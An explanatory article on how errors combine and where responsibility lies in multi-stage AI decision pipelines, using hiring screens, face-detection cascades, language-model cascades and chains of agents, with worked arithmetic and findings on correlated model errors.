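# Locating responsibility for outcomes inside multi-stage AI decision pipelines

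## What is a multi-stage decision pipeline, and what can "responsible" mean in one?

A multi-stage decision pipeline is a decision process in which the output of one step is the input of the next. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on how fairness carries through compound decisions, gives parole as an example. A defendant receives a risk score, the court sets a sentence if it convicts, and a parole board later considers both the score and the sentence when deciding on release. Such processes are older than computers, but models now do much of the sorting, scoring and summarising, often with a person signing off at the end. When the result is bad, it can be hard to tell which step to examine.

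For example, a company might receive 1,000 applications for ten similar posts. A model reads the CVs and rejects applicants who do not fit the job description. The rest sit a written test, which a second model scores, and the company rejects everyone below a cut-off. An agent then writes a one-page summary of each remaining applicant. An agent is a language model that carries out a task with some independence, for instance by opening files and choosing what to use. A recruiter reads the summaries and decides whom to hire.

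| Stage | Carried out by | Cases received | Cases passed on | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screen | a model | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Test | a second model and a cut-off | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Summary | an agent | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Decision | a recruiter | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Each row is a stage, which is one step of the pipeline carried out by a model, an agent, a rule or a person. A stage's pass rate is the share of the cases reaching it that it lets through, so the recruiter's 10% is a share of the 100 summaries, not of the 1,000 applicants. A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input.

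Real systems resemble this one but have more parts. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) describes an assistant that builds a profile of each candidate from documents and video, checks it against public data, scores it and leaves the final decision to a person. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona's public employment agency, where a vacancy passes through seven stages between the employer's request and the delivery of a shortlist.

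There is no agreed way to count the stages. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, divides hiring into five, from job design to the offer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds five within AI-assisted screening alone, starting with the extraction of data from the CV. The choice matters because people can trace a fault only to the stages they have defined. In the Barcelona audit, an analyst's choice of search keywords is a separate stage. If it were counted as part of "search", a badly chosen keyword would look like a failure of the search platform.

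### Filtering stages and transforming stages

A filtering stage passes some cases on and drops the others for good. The CV screen, the test and the recruiter's decision are all filtering stages. A transforming stage, such as the summary agent, rewrites or adds to the material and passes every case on.

Bower and colleagues formally define a filter as a function that produces a result for each case and a rule that passes or stops the case based on that result. In the example, the second model produces a test score, and the cut-off determines who is dropped. Different people may control the two parts. A vendor may have built the model while the company's staff chose the cut-off, and a candidate who misses by one point could have a complaint about either.

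Filtering and transforming stages also fail differently. If a filter passes an unsuitable applicant, a later stage may still catch the error, but no later stage receives the case of a suitable applicant the filter has dropped. A transforming stage drops no one, but it passes its errors on to later stages. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) studies a simple example of this, a chain of four stages that extract the facts of a problem, set up the calculation, compute it and format the answer. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so if the first copies a number wrongly, the final answer can be wrong even when the other three work flawlessly.

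Whether a later stage can recover therefore depends a good deal on what the earlier stage passes to it. A recruiter can compare a summary with the CV only if they receive both. Even a stage that runs well has no influence if its output goes no further. The hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025) separate running a stage from passing on its output. An AI interviews applicants before a recruiter reviews them. One experiment varies whether the applicant is invited to the interview, and the other varies whether the recruiter sees the resulting report.

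A filter can also reject the right person while working exactly as its designers intended. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills for the job but a poor CV, because nobody taught her how to write one. Rejecting her is correct as an assessment of her CV but a mistake given the purpose of the pipeline.

### Hurdles and compensation

Personnel psychologists call a filtering stage a hurdle. In multiple-hurdle selection, applicants take the assessments in sequence, and anyone who misses a cut-off is rejected at that stage. In compensatory selection, every applicant completes every assessment and the employer ranks them on a combined score, so a strong result can offset a weak one. An applicant with a weak CV who would have had the best test score might get the job under compensatory selection, but multiple-hurdle selection would reject her on her CV before she took the test.

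The main argument for hurdles is that they save time, labour and money. Compensatory selection is generally more reliable, as Ock and Oswald (2018) note in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, but it requires giving every test to every applicant. Hurdles reserve the expensive assessments for applicants who pass the cheap ones. The US Office of Personnel Management, in *Designing a Competency-Based Assessment Strategy Aligned to the Job Analysis*, advises federal agencies to use a multiple-hurdle structure and to begin with screens that put little burden on applicants.

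Many pipelines mix the designs. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a manual for the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, works through a case in which three cheap measures are combined into one score, and only candidates who clear a cut-off get an interview. The company's CV screen could work in the same way, with long experience making up for a missing degree. But a strong result on the screen can't make up for a weak one on the test, or vice versa. The manual warns analysts against treating a real sequence of hurdles as one compensatory score just to make the calculation easier.

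A compensatory design rejects people on their total score rather than on any single assessment. In a hurdle design, a rejection always happens at one particular stage, but that stage is not necessarily responsible for the outcome, because its decision may have been correct given bad information from an earlier stage.

### Three research traditions

Knowledge about pipelines comes from fields that have had rather little contact with one another. Personnel psychology is the oldest of the three used here. In *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004) observe that employers often select people through a series of tests, and ask how to establish that a test in such a series predicts job performance.

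The cascade, a series of classifiers in which each receives only what the earlier ones passed on, came from computer vision. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes one that finds faces in photographs. A detector has to examine an enormous number of small regions in each image, and nearly all of them contain no face. The first classifier in the cascade needs very little computation, and its threshold is set to pass almost every face while rejecting many of the regions without one. The regions that pass go to a slightly more complex classifier, and so on through 38 stages. A region rejected at any stage is not processed further. In an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues, a fast network similarly picked out candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one.

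The most recent tradition studies chains of language-model agents, in which one agent might plan, another search and a third write. *CoLFA* (2026) describes the result of such a system as forming gradually through the division of work, the handoffs and the later processing. Researchers in this field use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Many stages in these chains transform material rather than filter cases, so they usually lose accuracy, whereas stages in a hiring pipeline lose candidates.

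Applying this to hiring takes some care. Viola and Jones trained all their stages towards one goal, and they knew which of their training images contained a face. A hiring company rarely has either advantage. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems assembled from parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models that different vendors built. A company also does not normally learn how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

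### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose Marta, an accounts clerk with nine years' experience, applies to the company. Her CV passes the screen and she does well in the test. The agent then writes in its summary that she has two years' experience. The CV is clear, but the agent occasionally makes such mistakes, in no pattern anyone has found. The recruiter, who wants at least five years' experience and has a hundred summaries to get through, rejects her without opening her CV. The recruiter would have hired her if the summary had given the correct figure.

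In the causal sense, the responsible stage is the one that made the difference. The most obvious answer is the summary agent, because if it had written "nine" instead of "two", the recruiter would have read on and Marta would have got the job. The recruiter is also a defensible answer, since Marta would have got the job if the recruiter had opened her CV. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing between them by counting an actor as causally responsible if it was a cause of the event, whether or not it was the main one. Singling out one stage requires a theory of causation, and the theories disagree.

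In the diagnostic sense, the responsible stage is the one worth repairing, which depends on future cases and on cost. The company licenses the agent's language model and cannot retrain it, and errors without a pattern give an engineer little to work on. But if the recruiter's screen showed the employment dates from the CV beside each summary, the recruiter would have caught this error and would probably catch others like it. The repair therefore belongs at the recruiter's stage, even though the false figure arose earlier.

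In a real example of the same gap, an image-captioning system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces the caption through three components. The first listed a blender with low confidence, the second built an implausible sentence around the word, and the third picked that sentence as the best. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) finds it hard to blame any single component for this caption and asks which one a team with a limited budget should improve first. Nushi and colleagues propose having people correct one component's output by hand, running the rest of the system on the corrected output, and checking whether the final caption improves. Sometimes the caption gets worse because a later component had adapted to the earlier one's mistakes, so the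 component with the most errors is not necessarily the one to fix.

Accountability, the remaining sense, belongs to the person or body that must explain the outcome and remedy it. In Marta's case, neither the agent nor the screen layout can be accountable. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system recognizes AI systems as legal persons, so they can have tasks but no legal duties or liability. Her complaint goes to the company, even if the agent came from a vendor and the company cannot inspect how it works.

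Porter and colleagues use a taxonomy, derived from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that has four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Accountability as described here covers the last three, while the diagnostic sense comes from engineering and is not part of Hart's scheme. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on the same taxonomy, adds that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. The two statements are consistent if liability requires that someone in the chain, not necessarily the party that pays, caused the harm.

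Research on agents often runs these senses together, so who is responsible depends on the definition used. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, and also treats it as the most actionable point for repair. In Marta's case, the summary agent would be both the source of the decisive error and the place to fix it, although the company can do little about the agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a later stage if that stage had the explicit job of checking for such errors and missed one. Under this rule, the recruiter is at fault if the recruiter's instructions included comparing each summary with the CV, even though the events are the same.

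The recruiter's position is also awkward because responsibility and real authority can lie at different stages of the same pipeline. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* places responsibility for the final decision with the human recruiter. *Resume-ing Control* relays a warning from earlier research that the real authority often lies further upstream, in how an AI system frames and filters the data before any person steps in. Marta's recruiter, for example, had full authority to hire her but had a false reason not to.

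### Why the final result cannot separate them

An end-to-end measure covers the final outcomes of all the cases that entered the pipeline. For the company, it might be the share of suitable applicants who were wrongly rejected. Marta counts as one wrongful rejection, and she would count the same if the CV screen had dropped her, if the second model had marked her test wrongly, or if the recruiter had misjudged an accurate summary. The measure shows how often the whole process fails, which no check of a single stage can do, but it can't show what happened in a particular case. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025), which deals with AI systems that operate websites, concludes that improvement remains guesswork without a view of the intermediate stages.

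Good results can also hide faults. Suppose the agent records another candidate's twelve years of experience as six, and the recruiter hires him anyway because six is enough. The end-to-end measure records a success, and the fault is still there for the next applicant. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that retrieve documents and then have a language model answer from them, where checking only the answer passes runs in which an earlier stage went wrong.

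A trace, the stored record of what each stage received, did and passed on, would reveal the agent's error in both cases. Many organisations do not keep one. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found no record of which candidates the search had left out, or of the analysts' reasons for keeping or discarding the rest. Even a complete trace would not show how much a repair would help, which someone has to test, or who must answer for the outcome, which depends on roles, contracts and law. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a CV parser that shows no bias on its own but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and thresholds. The employer still has to answer to the applicants, even though the vendor can cite a test that found no bias in the parser.

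## How do errors combine when each stage filters cases?

The easiest pipeline to analyse consists only of filtering stages. Two rates describe each stage: the true-positive rate, which is the share of good cases it passes, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of bad cases it passes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them are qualified. Three stages each pass 90% of the qualified applicants and 30% of the rest, and their errors are independent.

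| | Qualified | Unqualified | Qualified share | Qualified people lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 | 20% | |
| After stage 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% | 20 |
| After stage 2 | 162 | 72 | 69% | 18 |
| After stage 3 | 146 | 22 | 87% | 16 |

The stages reject unqualified people at a much higher rate than qualified people, so precision, the qualified share of those who remain, rises at every stage. But the stages also reject 54 qualified people, more than a quarter of the qualified total. The first stage rejects more of them than any later stage, but only because it receives more. If the company reversed the order, the stage that now comes last would reject 20 qualified people instead of 16. The number of qualified people each stage rejects therefore doesn't show which stage is the worst.

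### The product rules

The probability that a qualified applicant survives is the probability of passing stage 1, times the probability of passing stage 2 after passing stage 1, times the probability of passing stage 3 after passing both. With d for a stage's true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate, the rates for the whole pipeline are

D = d₁ × d₂ × d₃ and F = f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

These rules always hold if each rate describes the cases that reach the stage. But vendors usually test a model in isolation, on a full range of cases. A company can multiply these stand-alone rates only if the errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among qualified applicants, passing one stage does not change the chance of passing the next, and likewise among unqualified ones. The condition applies to each group separately because any two useful tests will often agree across the whole pool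 just by being right.

The odds that a random applicant is qualified start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Each stage multiplies these odds by d/f, which is 3 here, so after three stages they are 27 to 4, a precision of 87%. Adding a stage raises precision whenever d is above f, but if d is below 100%, it also lowers each qualified applicant's chance of getting through.

### The face-detection cascade

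Viola and Jones (2004) give the classic arithmetic in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*. If each of ten stages passes 99% of faces and 30% of everything else, the cascade finds about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) and wrongly passes about six in a million non-face regions (0.30¹⁰). Each stage can wrongly pass nearly a third of the non-faces it sees, but it must pass almost every face, because ten stages that each passed 90% of faces would keep just 35% of them.

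The false-positive rate has to be tiny because faces are rare. One test set has 507 faces among 75 million regions. At the rates above, a cascade would find about 460 of the faces and still raise about 440 false alarms.

The developer trains the cascade one stage at a time, after setting a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum detection rate for each stage and a false-positive target for the whole cascade. A learning method called AdaBoost builds the first stage by adding simple image features one by one, giving more weight to the examples it has got wrong so far. After each addition, the training program lowers the stage's threshold until it meets the minimum detection rate. It stops adding features once the false-positive rate is also within its limit. If the whole cascade still passes too many non-faces, the program runs it on images without faces and uses the regions it wrongly passes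 as non-face examples for training the next stage.

The developer trains each stage on the mistakes of the stages before it and measures progress on the whole cascade so far. This keeps later stages from repeating earlier ones, but their task is harder because earlier stages have already removed the easy non-faces. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten small classifiers with one large classifier that used the same total number of features. They found little difference in accuracy, but the cascade was almost ten times faster.

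Ordinary training does not suit the stages of a face-detection cascade well, because it minimises total errors rather than missed faces. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones changed AdaBoost to penalise missed faces more heavily in every round, which halved the false positives at a detection rate of 91%.

When a company buys three finished screening models, nobody has trained the second model on the first one's mistakes, and the two may well make the same ones.

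### When stages share their mistakes

In the hiring example, suppose all three stages make identical mistakes. The first stage passes 180 qualified and 240 unqualified people, and the other two pass all of them, so precision stays at 43%. Independent errors would raise precision to 87%, but 34 fewer qualified people would get through.

Most real stages lie somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

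p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both accept 5%, ten times as many.

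The same formula applies to the first two hiring stages. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among both qualified and unqualified people, 156 unqualified people pass both stages instead of 72, and 171 qualified people pass instead of 162. Precision is then 52%, compared with 69% when errors are independent and 43% after the first stage alone, so a moderate correlation removes most of the precision gained from the second stage.

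Independent errors are close to the worst case for qualified applicants. If three stages each wrongly reject 10% of 200 qualified applicants, 20 people are lost when the stages all reject the same ones, 54 when their errors are independent, and 60 when their errors never overlap. Making the stages more different therefore mainly helps to keep unqualified people out, and does little to give qualified people a fair chance.

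### How often do models share mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

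They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV and a job description, and labelled 450 of the pairings by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their departures from the human ratings was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, which would make both models seem wrong in the same direction.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The firms acted in parallel rather than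 in sequence. The 20% figure is also not a rate of wrongful rejection, because some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

The pattern holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation, gives the number of independent judges equivalent to n correlated ones. The three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to 3.5.

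Voting helps less when models make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In 2001, Viola and Jones reported that a vote among three face detectors brought only a modest gain because the detectors' errors were correlated.

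People share errors too, but apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

Some evidence, however, suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met set criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, partly because GPT-5.4 was stricter than the others on the coding tasks. Errors with this little overlap can still be correlated, since two judges that each erred independently on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

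Choosing stages from different vendors is a weak remedy for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. It also depended on the models' individual error rates, and a less similar partner can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but a vote of eleven mixed judges was less accurate (91.5%) than the three leading models alone (93.3%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even specialised decision models and language models erred in the same places, so chaining them gained little.

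A company can directly measure how often two stages fail together by running both on the same labelled cases, including those the first would reject. With more than two stages, measuring pairs is not enough. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that on open-ended questions all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from pairwise correlations.

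When labels aren't available, Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### When any stage can raise an alarm

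In other pipelines, one positive result is enough to flag a case. A bank might run ten fraud checks on every payment and hold the payment if any of them flags it. If each check catches 30% of frauds, ten independent checks catch 97% of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But false alarms accumulate too. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, the bank holds almost 10% of them, and at 5% per check it holds 40%. If the checks tend to raise the same false alarms, the bank holds fewer honest payments, but if they also tend to miss the same frauds, it catches fewer frauds.

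Wrongful rejections in hiring accumulate this way because any one stage can reject an applicant. The company could instead require applicants to pass only one stage, or two of the three. With the same 1,000 applicants and independent errors, these rules produce very different results.

| Rule | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three stages | 146 | 22 | 87% |
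| Pass at least two | 194 | 173 | 53% |
| Pass at least one | 200 | 526 | 28% |

No rule is best for every purpose. A company that has to interview everyone who passes will probably prefer the first rule, while a hospital screening for a treatable disease might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a patient. The looser rules also cost more to run, because cases that fail the first stage still go on to later ones.

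### Language-model cascades

A language-model cascade filters questions to save money rather than to reject cases. Each question goes first to a small, cheap model. If that model's confidence is above a threshold, the cascade returns its answer. Otherwise, the question goes to a larger model. If the small model is confident but wrong, the larger one never receives the question.

The large model also does worse than its test results suggest. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, point out that its error rate rises on the questions it receives, because the small model has already answered the easy ones. Suppose the small model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 21 wrong. If the large model answered all 1,000, it would get 50 wrong, and that 5% error rate predicts 15 errors on the remaining 300. But if 40 of the 50 questions it gets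 wrong are among those 300, the cascade makes 61 errors rather than 36.

To predict such results, Zellinger and Thomson model how the confidence scores are correlated. They first convert each model's raw confidence into an estimated probability of being right, using a few hundred questions with known answers. Raw scores are often far too high. GPT-4o Mini reported complete certainty on 46% of the questions in one general-knowledge test but answered only 75% of the test correctly.

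Next they fit a distribution to each model's scores and link the scores of neighbouring models with a Gumbel copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one. Its single parameter is θ = 1/(1 − τ), where τ measures how similarly the two models rank the questions by confidence. If τ is 0, the scores are independent, and as τ approaches 1, the rankings become identical. Finally, they assume that each model's confidence depends only on that of the model before it. The probability that a question reaches the third model is then the probability that the first model is unsure, times the probability that the second is unsure given that the first was.

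A developer can then calculate the error rate and cost for any set of thresholds and search for the best set. Across six benchmarks, this method improved the trade-off between errors and cost by 4.3% on average for cascades of three or more models, compared with a standard search method. With 30 or fewer training examples, the gain was 10.2%. Models of similar size had the most similar confidence rankings, a pattern that probably extends beyond the 2024 models tested. On the general-knowledge test, τ was 0.21 between Llama's largest model and a much smaller one, and 0.57 between the largest and the next largest. Neighbours in a cascade may therefore be the models whose confidence rankings are most closely related.

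The assumptions hold only approximately. Earlier models in the chain often still helped predict a later one's success, and the copula fitted pairs of Llama models better than pairs from OpenAI and Qwen. A pipeline that combines several vendors' models may be harder to model this way.

### Hurdles compared with compensation

Passing or failing applicants at each stage separately also wastes information, because it treats someone who narrowly misses a cut-off the same as someone who misses it widely. Compensatory selection avoids this by ranking everyone on a combined score. According to the personnelSelectionUtility manual, Ock and Oswald's 2018 comparison found that compensatory selection often selects people who perform better in the job, but that pass-or-fail stages can still give a better return once testing costs are included.

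The manual's simulation has 500 applicants for 100 posts. The compensatory design costs $1,000 per applicant, or $500,000 in total. In the hurdle design, every applicant takes the cheap tests, which cost $100 per person, and only the top quarter get the $900 interview, so the total is $162,500. The people selected are expected to perform 0.586 standard deviations above the applicant average in the compensatory design and 0.570 in the hurdle design. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $60,000, the net benefit of the hurdle design is about $237,000 higher.

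The saving on tests is reliable, but the performance gap is too small for a simulation of this size to measure well. Another run in the manual, with the same costs and value of performance but fewer simulated applicants, finds the compensatory design better by $429,000. The example shows that hurdles can save a lot of money with little or no loss of quality, but it can't establish which design is better overall.

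### How many tests before a rejection?

An employer with an unreliable test can also give more tests before deciding. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) model this in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*. In their simple model, candidates are either skilled or unskilled, each test is wrong with a fixed probability, and the errors are independent given the candidate's skill.

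In one of their examples, half the candidates are skilled, each test is wrong a third of the time, and the employer can give 18 tests per hire. If everyone must take the same number of tests, the employer hires the smallest share of unskilled people by giving three tests and requiring a pass on all of them. Only one hire in nine is then unskilled, but the employer rejects 70% of the skilled candidates. It rejects even candidates who pass two of the three tests, although they have a two-in-three chance of being skilled, compared with one in two for an untested candidate.

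Deciding after each result is more efficient. The employer updates the probability that the candidate is skilled, hires once it is high enough, rejects once it falls below that of a new candidate, and otherwise keeps testing. Cohen and colleagues prove that this minimises the average number of tests for the chosen hiring and rejection levels.

Under this rule, the employer rejects anyone who fails the first test, because that person immediately looks worse than a new candidate. If tests are wrong 20% of the time, the employer rejects 20% of skilled candidates after the first test, and later failures bring the total to almost 25%. Making more tests available does not help candidates who are rejected before they can take them. The employer can reject fewer skilled candidates by continuing to test people who look somewhat worse than a new candidate, but this requires more tests per hire. Cohen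 and colleagues propose this approach for groups whose skills the tests measure less accurately.

Their model assumes an endless supply of candidates, so the employer loses little by rejecting any one of them. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which may not be true if the employer retests with a similar AI model. If one AI model underrates a CV because of its unusual layout, another with the same weakness will probably underrate it too, and the employer will have paid for a second test that adds little information.

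## How do errors travel when AI agents pass work to each other?

Agents that transform material pass on their mistakes with the work. Suppose the hiring company replaces its summary agent with a chain of ten agents that extract facts from the CV, compare them with the job description and write the summary. If each agent independently introduces a fault into 5% of the sound work it receives, and no agent corrects anything, about 40% of the final summaries will contain a fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

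In that calculation, every error is permanent. But later agents sometimes notice and correct errors in practice, and even a modest amount of correction changes the result greatly.

### A model with repair

Let e be the share of work that is faulty after some step. The introduction rate a is the share of sound work that the next agent spoils, and the repair rate r is the share of faulty work that it puts right. After the next step, the faulty share is

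e(1 − r) + (1 − e)a.

The left-hand term is faulty work that the agent fails to repair, and the right-hand term is sound work that it spoils. With a = 5% and r = 20%, a chain that starts with sound material has 5% faulty work after the first agent. The second agent repairs a fifth of that, leaving 4%, and spoils 5% of the sound 95%, bringing the total to 8.75%.

The error rate grows more slowly at each stage because each agent receives more faulty work to repair and less sound work to spoil. It stops growing when agents repair as much work as they spoil, at er = (1 − e)a, which gives a limit of a/(a + r), or 20% here.

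| Agents in the chain | Faulty work, no repair | 20% repair | 50% repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 9% |

The limit does not depend on the first agent's error rate. If the first agent gets 40% of the work wrong and later agents have the same 5% and 20% rates, the faulty share falls to 35%, then 31%, and continues down towards 20%. The same later agents would raise the faulty share if it started below 20%, so errors can grow in one experiment and shrink in another without the results contradicting each other.

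The model is still crude. It assumes that work is either sound or faulty, that both rates stay constant along the chain, and that all faults are equally easy to repair.

### Planner, executor and critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often agents repair mistakes and how often they introduce them in chains of three agents. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. Comparing each answer with the correct one shows whether an agent repaired a mistake or introduced one.

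Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as 3.5 in one place and 4 in another). The tests used 263 standardised exam questions from AGIEval, 283 logic questions from LogiQA and 127 programming questions from PythonIO. The planners' error rates varied widely.

| Planner | AGIEval | LogiQA | PythonIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 15% | 1% |
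| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 29% | 11% |

The published repair rates look low because they are shares of all cases, including the many with nothing to repair. Claude has the highest rate as an executor, at 10%, and GPT-4o has the highest as a critic, at 5.2%. The paper describes the rates as aggregated across all experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval questions, and these counts agree exactly with the final accuracy of the eight pipelines on AGIEval.

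| Stage | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers after the stage (of 2,104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | | | 377 (17.9%) |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 (13.6%) |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 (10.8%) |

Executors corrected 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled 0.6% of the right ones. Critics also corrected 27% but spoiled 1%. At these rates, the model's limiting error rate is between 2% and 4%, far below the planners' 17.9%, so the error rate should fall along the chain, as it did.

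The averages combine very different results. Assuming the planners erred at their usual rates in every combination, Claude as executor corrected about half of the wrong answers it received, and GPT-4o corrected less than a tenth. But Claude often worked on GPT-4o's mistakes, while GPT-4o worked on Claude's and its own. An agent's correction rate depends on whose errors it receives as well as on the agent itself.

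Barrak concludes that most unrecoverable failures began with the plan. Of the 228 final errors, the critic introduced 19 and the executor at most 11, which leaves at least 198, or 87%, for the planner. But Barrak's rule assigns a failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong. The executor and the critic also saw the whole question and could have answered it correctly, so some of these failures may reflect questions that were too hard for any of the three. Finding the earliest mistake is therefore not enough to identify the step responsible.

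Accuracy also depended on the form of the handoff. In a simpler version of the pipeline, each agent passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. Gemini alone answered 99% of the PythonIO questions correctly, but after its answers passed through Claude and then GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72%, close to GPT-4o's own 69%, because the later agents replaced correct answers with wrong ones. With structured handoffs, which put each agent's output in a validated, consistent format, the same agents in the same order reached 99%.

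Some of these gains appear before later agents check the work. Structured handoffs raised the accuracy of an all-Claude pipeline on PythonIO from 61% to 98%, but Claude's answers as planner were already 96% correct in the structured version, so most of the improvement came before any other agent had read them. The pipelines also barely beat the best single model. Gemini alone scored 92.4% on AGIEval, and the best pipeline, three copies of Gemini, scored 93.5%. Barrak puts the extra cost of structured pipelines at two to three times that of a single model.

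### Fewer false claims, less information

Most agents write free text, which can be partly wrong. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through chains of two and three agents writing about ten topics, from the Roman Empire to vaccines. Each agent saw the original request and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each text into single claims, compared them with reference facts, had a language model judge them, and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content.

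The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 in the 250 three-agent chains, and from 0.41 to 0.35 in the 250 two-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims across handoffs and found that the next agent had corrected 35% of them and weakened 19%. Another 21% remained as unsupported claims, and 7% became worse.

Part of the fall comes from the order of the models. The averages by model and by position match to six decimal places, which means that GPT-5.3 wrote every first text in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 every second and LLaMA-3-70B every third. Another test, which ran all six orders, helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27 (lower is better), and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 in first place, so working from earlier drafts probably helps. That accounts for roughly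 0.09 of the 0.15 fall in the three-agent chains, and the choice of the last model accounts for most of the rest.

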